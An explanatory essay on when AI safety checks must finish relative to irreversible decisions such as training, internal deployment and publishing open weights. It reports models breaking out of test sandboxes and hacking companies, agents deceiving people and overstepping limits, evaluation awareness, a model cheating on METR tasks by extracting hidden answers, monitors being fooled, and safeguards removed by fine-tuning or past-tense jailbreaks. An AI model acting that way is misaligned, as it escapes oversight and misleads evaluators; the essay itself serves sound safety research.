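# AI safety checks that finish after the irreversible decision

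## What makes a safety check too late

A safety check on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test or review of what harm the model could do, run to help people decide what to do with it. Usually they are deciding whether to let customers use the model, with which restrictions, and when. Some of these decisions are irreversible, meaning that their main effects remain even after someone withdraws them. For example, a developer that has published a model for download cannot collect the copies. A check is too late to help with such a decision if its result arrives when the developer can no longer decide differently.

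### How developers make, test and release a model

The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text, answer questions, program and operate other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides their development into six stages. First, the developer collects and cleans data, a vast number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes this data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then shapes the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. In the last three stages, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat interface, filters and tools, releases it, and continues to monitor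 and update it.

The stages overlap. During post-training, developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the model does what they want, so the model being tested keeps changing. Testers who get access before release often get a checkpoint, a version saved during this process, which may differ from the model released to the public.

Developers release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, known as open weights, so that anyone can download, copy and modify the model. Before releasing a model either way, a company often has its own staff use it in their work, which is called internal deployment.

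Most checks before release are evaluations or red-teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a scored set of hacking exercises. Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or software, to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. Developers do much of this themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran its full set of safety evaluations, added red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and gathered feedback from nearly 200 partners with early access, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

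External evaluators also take part, including research groups such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, they can check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up under methods it did not choose, and they can add capacity where it is short. Their access mostly depends on the developer's goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told the news site Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. For example, Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, though it did give access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the trade publication ITPro in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to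 Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards in a report called a system card, which they typically publish along with the model. An outside reader who spots a gap in the testing from the card therefore usually spots it after launch.

### The timing condition

The time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release is the testing window. It is tempting to compare the length of the test with the length of the window and stop there, but a result also has to leave time for someone to use it. The full condition is:

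*start date + duration of the test + time to interpret and act on the result < last date on which the developer can change the decision*

The start date is the day when the tester gets a version close enough to the final model for the result to apply to that model too. The duration includes the time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the output. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, says that evaluators need time for all of these steps. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most methods and most of the large-scale risks it covers.

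After a check finishes, the developer still needs time to read the result, argue about it, and then retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch. A finding that arrives the evening before launch technically meets the deadline, but it leaves no time to fix anything. The developer can then realistically only launch as planned or call the launch off.

If a test takes 20 business days and the tester gets access six business days before launch, the test ends 14 business days after launch. If the developer then needs another five business days to understand the result and add a safeguard, the safeguard is ready 19 business days after launch. For the safeguard to be in place on launch morning, the tester would have had to start 25 business days, or five weeks, before launch.

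The six days are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November 2025, about six of them business days, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. A test of 20 business days starting the same day as the institute's would have ended on 10 December. The testing and release dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen collected system card passages with the help of an AI model and spot checks.

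The institute's check finished before the launch, though, presumably because the institute ran tests that fit the time. I expect testers usually respond to a short window by shrinking the test. This makes lateness hard to see in the record, because a shortage of time leads to less thorough tests rather than late ones.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can try basic prompting, public benchmarks and known attacks, and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, build software around the model to bring out its full ability, or repeat a failed run.

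Sometimes a tester can tell in advance that a check will not finish in time. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

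The obvious remedy is to start testing earlier. But a model may change a good deal over 20 business days, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so an early test may describe a version that nobody releases. This problem gets worse as developers retrain faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the OpenAI model of that name, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.1, was trained largely within a week. A four-week test could outlast several versions trained that quickly.

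The deadline for a safety check can also come before the public launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Axios quoted the remark in July 2026, a week after OpenAI models undergoing safety testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. To help prevent such harm, a check has to finish before the developer starts the risky training run, test or internal use.

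### Late, blind and overruled checks

When a flaw surfaces after release, the safety check may have finished too late. But the testers may also have finished in time and used a method that could not reveal the flaw. Or the developer may have gone ahead with the release even though the check had revealed the flaw in time.

Safety checks can miss problems for many reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Anyone relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change, however early they started testing. Other researchers jailbroke models, meaning they got past the models' safety training, just by putting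 harmful requests in the past tense. A test set without such requests would not detect this weakness.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists this evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment evaluations show. Running the same tests for another week would produce more data with the same defect.

More time fills some gaps in testing, because evaluators can build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to trust the results. But the type of access can matter more than time. Most external evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. Charnock and colleagues report that methods that use access to a model's internal workings have uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting missed. A tester without that access may go on missing them for months.

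An overruled check is a different kind of failure, because the testers did their job. A company may overrule them because delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Little prevents it from doing so. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Extra weeks give critics inside the company longer to make their case, but don't guarantee that the company will act on it.

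A developer can release a model after a worrying result without overruling the safety check. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Those safeguards may not have been strong enough, but the result did change what the developers released.

Classifying a case requires knowing when the result arrived and what it said about the flaw. A check was late if its result came after the decision, or if it reported the flaw beforehand but left no time to act. If the result came before the decision and did not mention the flaw, the check was blind. If it reported the flaw in time and changed nothing, someone overruled it. Outsiders often lack both facts because developers disclose little of what they learn from internal tests.

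It matters whether a check is late, blind or overruled because each problem needs a different fix. Enough extra time will always fix a late check. A blind check may need a better method or deeper access, and an overruled check needs someone with the authority to stop the release.

### Withdrawing a model and repairing the harm

If a problem turns up after launch, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off. That reverses the decision to launch, but it doesn't undo what people did with the model in the meantime.

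Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. If a hosted model turns out to be far better at breaking into computer networks than its tests indicated, and the developer withdraws it within a day, an intruder who used it that morning still has the stolen files. With open weights, nobody can recall the published copies, but some harm can still be corrected. If the flaw is that the model often gets dates wrong, users can correct most of the damage themselves.

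Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer has "resolved" a serious incident once it has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risks. An incident can therefore count as resolved while the harm remains. The Code also lists permanent changes, and lasting changes that take extraordinary effort to remedy, among the features that can make a risk more serious.

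The last date in the timing condition therefore depends on the harm as well as on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If a hosted model writes poor Welsh, finishing the check two weeks after launch does little harm, because the developer can correct the model and users can redo the work. A check for dangerous hacking ability has to finish early enough for the developer to act on the result before anyone who might misuse the model gets access to it, even if the developer can withdraw the model later.

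## Listing the decisions that cannot be undone

When a safety check must finish depends on which decision it is meant to inform. The public launch is the most visible decision, but by then the developer has already trained the model, stored its weights, let staff work with it and often given partners early access. Any of those earlier decisions can do lasting damage, and a check that finishes just before launch is too late to inform them.

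The table lists the decisions in the order a developer usually makes them. Not every model goes through all seven. For example, a developer may publish a model's weights but never serve the model to customers, or may keep a model internal permanently.

| Decision | What the developer can withdraw | What remains afterwards | Check to finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | It can stop the run and delete the checkpoints | Copies that someone has already taken; anything the model did to outside systems during training | A forecast of the model's abilities; a test of the training environment's security |
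| Storing the weights | It can delete its own copies | Stolen copies | A security test against the thieves most likely to want the model |
| Internal deployment | It can cut off staff and agents | Code, data and newer models that the model helped to make; harm from misuse by staff | Evaluations for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour; a test of internal monitoring |
| Access for selected partners | It can close their accounts | What partners made or learned; the weights, if partners received them | Red-teaming of the partners' version; a review of the partners' security |
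| Public access through the developer's servers | It can restrict or switch off the model | Harm already done with the model's help | Misuse evaluations; red-teaming of the safeguards |
| Building the model into customers' products | It can end the service, usually after notice | Products and habits that depend on the model; decisions people made with it | A test inside the product; a trial of a replacement model |
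| Publishing open weights | It can remove its own download page | Every copy and every modified version | Misuse evaluations on a version whose safeguards the testers have trained away |

Each check has to finish early enough for the developer to act on the result before making the decision in the same row. Passing one check doesn't excuse the developer from another. For example, red-teaming the safeguards doesn't test whether a thief could copy the weights.

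### Training the model and storing its weights

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why launch is the wrong deadline for many checks. Testing before sale works for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal the weights, or steal the methods and build a similar model. Employees could misuse the model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Or an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, could pursue goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside machines, possibly while the company is still training it. Testing before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late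 for misuse or misbehaviour that has already happened.

In a footnote, METR adds that training a model is "much less reversible" than using it internally or releasing it, because the weights still exist after the company stops training and a thief can still take them. By contrast, if the company takes the model off its public interface, outsiders can no longer misuse it there, and if staff stop using it, the risks from their use stop too.

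The comparison works for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights is less reversible than training, because anyone can then copy them without having to steal them. METR also leaves out deletion, which undoes most of the decision to train if the company deletes every checkpoint before anyone copies one. But few companies would want to delete a model that took months of computing, and they would have to be sure that no copy had already been taken.

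Before training starts there is no model to evaluate, so the developer has to forecast what the model will be able to do. METR recommends that companies not develop models their safeguards could not handle, and that they secure their weights before developing more powerful models. Security is the more urgent of the two, because an intruder can steal a usable checkpoint long before training ends. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

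### Internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would deploy their most advanced future systems internally first, and they now do. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people at both companies are debating whether to release future frontier models at all. If a company keeps a model internal, a check scheduled for its release never happens.

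Marius Hobbhahn was referring to this earlier stage when he wrote, in the July post that Axios quoted, that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. He was concerned about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

The break-in at Hugging Face supported this view, as did disclosures that soon followed. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies in its own testing. The models had been running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on public versions, so an internal model can be more dangerous than the same model after launch. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) recounts that in September OpenAI reported another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing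 the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development.

The incidents also complicate the schedule. A developer should measure a model's hacking ability before giving it access to real networks, but a capable model may break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, during the measurement. Someone therefore has to check the sandbox before the test begins.

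Hobbhahn's remark is too sweeping for some kinds of misuse. A stranger who wants help making a weapon can't get it from a model that only staff can reach, short of stealing the model or recruiting an insider, so release is still the step that gives most strangers access. METR criticizes testing before release but calls it likely necessary. Apollo also has an interest in the question because it now offers earlier testing. In November, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use.

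The broadest outside look at internal deployment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and told it how staff used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

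METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. They also could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

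The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. This would have been harder for a real model, because the researcher planned the attacks in private notes that the monitors didn't cover. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attacks almost immediately if they had covered those notes.

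These findings depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of the four could have left the exercise without METR telling the public, and all could remove non-public details about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions. By December, the findings' age is a bigger problem. METR expected agents to become substantially better within months at making rogue deployments robust, so a developer should not rely on the March finding that it could shut one down.

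An internal model leaves behind a lot of work, even when nothing visibly goes wrong. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that by late September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If Anthropic found a serious flaw in such a model and cut off its staff's access, it would still have the model's code, experiments and data. Staff could review this work, but they would first need to know what to look for. Apollo Research worries in particular that a misaligned model could interfere with how the company trains the next model.

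The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, thinks that building a model's successor is far more dangerous than releasing the model to the public. He reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. Patel would go further and require that the model first be in public use for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research.

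Patel argues that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor. This doesn't quite follow, since a model might be unfit for release only because determined strangers would jailbreak it, and a small group of vetted engineers has little reason to do that. But he is right that a company whose monitors are too weak for public use has no good reason to trust them around its next model. Even without his amendment, a waiting period would give testers a usable deadline. Sixty days include about 42 business days, enough to run a 20-day test twice, or to run it once and spend a month acting on the result.

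### Partners, the public and the off switch

Selected partners usually reach a model through the developer's servers, and the developer can close their accounts if something goes wrong. It loses that control if it gives them the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses this leak to show that a model can spread without its developer's checks. A developer that gives weights to partners should therefore first finish the checks it would do before releasing the weights openly, unless it has very good reason to trust every partner's security.

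Once the public has access, the developer no longer chooses who the users are. The misuse evaluations and red-teaming have to be complete by then, along with any safeguards they show to be necessary.

A hosted launch is arguably reversible, since the developer can switch the model off at any time. Anthropic, for example, rolled back its public model Fable 5 for a period in 2026. Switching a model off stops further misuse through the service everywhere at once, which is an advantage over open weights.

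A developer can shut down its own service, but this doesn't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights. The thief can keep running the model on other machines, without the developer's filters. Shutting down the service also can't undo harm that users have already done.

A developer may also be able to switch a model off but unwilling to do it. Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that build it into their services, as Miriam Vogel of EqualAI pointed out to Axios. When the developer withdraws a model, those companies have to move to another one, and their prompts and filters may not work as well with it. A responsible bank would test the replacement before customers use it. During that testing, the developer is under pressure to keep the flawed model running.

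Individual users can exert the same pressure. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the models users could choose. Many objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmer manner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Because OpenAI was replacing an older product rather than responding to an emergency, the episode is weak evidence of what it would do with a model it believed was dangerous. I expect a company would resist complaints more firmly in that case. Still, the withdrawal was technically trivial, and protests reversed it within days. Findings from a check that finishes a year after launch have to be more persuasive than findings from one that finishes the day before, because people will have built their work and routines around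 the model.

The restoration also shows that withdrawing a hosted model is easy to undo, as long as the developer keeps the weights. If a late check raises a serious worry and the evidence is unclear, the developer can switch the model off, investigate, and bring it back if the worry is unfounded. Customers lose some time and patience. If the worry is justified and the developer has left the model running, the developer may be unable to repair the harm.

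### Publishing open weights

A developer that releases open weights has no such option. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls these releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, since anyone with a copy can keep using it and pass it on. Z.AI, a Chinese company that has itself released open models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so at least one developer of open models accepts this point.

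The developer also can't see who is running the model or for what purpose, so it may never learn that a particular attack involved its model. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the companies and hobbyists using the old one decide whether to switch. The flaw can then persist in every product built on the old weights.

Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, here examples of the model complying with harmful requests. Researchers have so far had little success in making models that resist this. A November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the protective techniques. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough.

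*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers methods that try to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Steps and examples are not directly comparable, but either way the effort is tiny compared with training the model. Much of this evidence dates from 2025, and newer methods may withstand more.

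Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models requires substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the danger mainly to well-resourced groups. But a single group that removes the safeguards can upload the altered model for everyone else. Developers also sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid fine-tuning service, so restricting open weights would leave part of the problem in place. This is a fair point about the safety of closed models, but their release is still easier to reverse. A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training examples, delete the altered model or close the service, but it has no such control over copies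 of weights it has published.

Because users can remove the safeguards, a developer should not base its decision to publish on how well the model refuses harmful requests. The Singapore document says that a worst-case assessment has to cover what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Testers have to remove the model's refusals themselves and then measure how much it helps with a task such as a cyberattack. Estimating the true worst case is still an open problem because a later attacker may have better methods than the testers. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to require extra precautions at a lower level of ability than developers of closed models do.

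The most durable protection may have to come much earlier. The 2025 update reports evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the pre-training data prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly. A developer can only do this before pre-training. If it discovers a dangerous ability shortly before publication, it can add refusals that users will strip out, keep the weights private, or train a new model from filtered data. A developer that means to publish a model therefore has to decide what to filter months before the release, and probably before anyone has a model to test.

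Publishing a model's weights can be the right decision even though it can't be undone. People can run an open model on their own computers without sending private data to a company, adapt it to languages that large developers neglect, or use it to defend their networks. Independent researchers can also examine it far more closely than a closed one. But most of them get the weights on the same day as everyone else, so although their findings can protect users and improve the next model, they come too late to affect the decision to publish this one.

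Open models are also close behind closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated the gap from how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cited a figure of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. These figures all measure general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

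If the gap stays at three to four months, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its newest closed model can expect an open model to have the same ability within that time, with safeguards that anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove. Defenders have until then to prepare. A four-week test that starts the day the closed model launches uses up almost a third of a 93-day head start.

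## Estimating how long each check takes and starting it earlier

Running the test is often the shortest part of a safety check. METR, for example, regularly measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these runs take about a day, so doubling the number of computers would save at most half a day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

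### Where the time goes

METR's one to two weeks don't include the time spent designing the tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, ten months after the first version. It added 73 tasks. It changed 53 and removed 15, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest, understandably, since each timing takes an expert at least a working day.

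AI models can't yet take over this work. In November METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's own account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

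Once the tests exist, the testers need a working connection to the model. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and debug whatever is new in its programming interface. For an open-weight model, they have to find a host that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of their private tasks.

Next, evaluators have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. An AI agent works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes back the results. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold, but estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The task sets weren't identical, but a rushed tester who tried only the Codex scaffold would probably have badly underestimated the model.

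METR then starts the runs, and often has to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Software scores most attempts, but people still check whether the model cheated and whether its token budget, the limit on how much text it can process, was large enough. Several reviewers go through the suspicious runs before METR does its final analysis.

The developer may also review the report. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This review needn't delay the developer's decision, because the developer can read the findings first, but it does delay outsiders who want to influence that decision.

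Other checks can be much faster or slower than METR's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) write in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a large set of automated benchmarks can take several days. Records of expert red-teaming mostly show how long testers had, rather than how long they needed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, according to the system card passages that miclchen collected. Charnock and colleagues observe that testers with one to three weeks often find only obvious vulnerabilities, which suggests that a thorough job takes longer.

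| Check | Realistic duration | What more computers can shorten | What they can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Hours to several days | Most of the running and scoring | Setting up access; investigating odd results |
| Long agent tasks | At least one to two weeks, with the tasks already built | The queue of runs | Each single run; elicitation; human review for cheating |
| Expert red-teaming | Several days for a first look, more than three weeks for a thorough one | Automated attacks | The time experts need to learn the model's weaknesses and invent new attacks |
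| Randomized trial with people | Several months | Some of the analysis | Recruitment, training and the participants' work |

More computers can shorten a test that consists of many separate runs, but they don't shorten an individual run, because an agent has to see the result of one step before taking the next. The developer can shorten a ten-hour run only by making the model respond faster. This limit will matter more as evaluators add longer tasks to keep up with better models.

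The durations also assume that the testers are available. METR took 25 days after launch to publish its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 days for Opus 4.6. But its list, as updated on 8 May 2026, still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every model. A developer that wants a particular evaluator should book it well before the model is ready.

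### A trial that took almost eight months

Randomized trials with people are the slowest of these checks, but unlike benchmarks, they can show whether a model actually helps someone do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

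The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

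Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and got further on most intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no help at all and more than double the success rate.

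The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a 90% chance would have required more than 400 people in each group. A team with several laboratories could train that many people at once without lengthening the eight weeks, but it would need longer to recruit them.

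Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. The participants had started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. By publication, Anthropic had been selling Claude Opus 4.6 for 13 days, and METR had already measured GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon was 121 minutes for o3, 101 minutes for Opus 4 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6's predecessor. These figures measure software work, so they don't show how much better the newer models were at helping in a laboratory, but they make it risky to assume that the trial's result still held.

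Faster analysis would not have produced results before GPT-5 came out, because OpenAI launched it two weeks before the last session. The models that participants started with were already on sale when the trial began, so the trial could not have informed the decision to release them. It could inform later decisions, for example by showing that good scores on biology benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps a novice. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because better tools or more practice could help users get more out of the models.

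This trial tracked intermediate steps, which a future trial could use to report earlier. Participants with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. A developer could act on a difference like that after a few weeks, though it would have to guess whether the people who got further would eventually have finished.

### Ruling out rare failures

A trial with people needs a lot of time for each participant. Tests for rare failures need a great many runs, though each run may take only seconds.

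Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately:

*upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above about 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high, because if people use the model 100 million times a day, it means 1,000 failures daily. To rule out more than about one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of use.

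Computers can greatly shorten this kind of test by running many trials at once. If each trial is a single answer that takes ten seconds, 300,000 trials run 1,000 at a time take 50 minutes. If each trial is an agent task that takes an hour, they take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days.

Grading takes longer to speed up. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will send people 300 out of 300,000 to read, which is 50 hours of work at ten minutes each. A grader that misses failures is worse, because the test then understates the failure rate. If it misses half of them, the true upper bound on that rate is twice the reported one.

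The schedule also has to allow time for an unlucky result, so that the testers don't have to ask for an extra week just before launch. Suppose the testers need to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the true rate is ten times lower, at 1 in a million. There is still a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 trials. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 474,000 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000.

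The 3/*n* rule only covers the mix of prompts that the testers used. If real users ask different questions, or attackers search for the prompts that work best, the failure rate can be much higher. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't fix this, but it can find many failures that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Small changes in wording, even innocent ones, could shift a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

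Researchers have found two ways to use fewer trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. It first estimates the probability that each prompt in a small test set will produce an answer showing the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, because a prompt that has never produced such an answer in testing may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

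They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. By extending the line, they can estimate the probability for the riskiest of 90,000 prompts after testing only 900. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

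A factor of ten can still separate an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten prompts and the assumption that deployment prompts resemble the test set. An attacker who learns from failed attempts breaks that assumption.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers that testers need for each prompt. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and collect answers from this altered version. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the altered version would. They average these weights over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero, to estimate the original model's failure rate.

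This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 answers and no failures only rules out rates above 0.6%. However, testers need access to the model's internal activity and its output probabilities, which most external evaluators lack.

### When the model cheats or recognises the test

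The calculation above is valid only if testers can tell a success from a failure. In June 2026 METR found this surprisingly hard with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR good access by the standards of such tests: the final checkpoint, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to get a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In other cases its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

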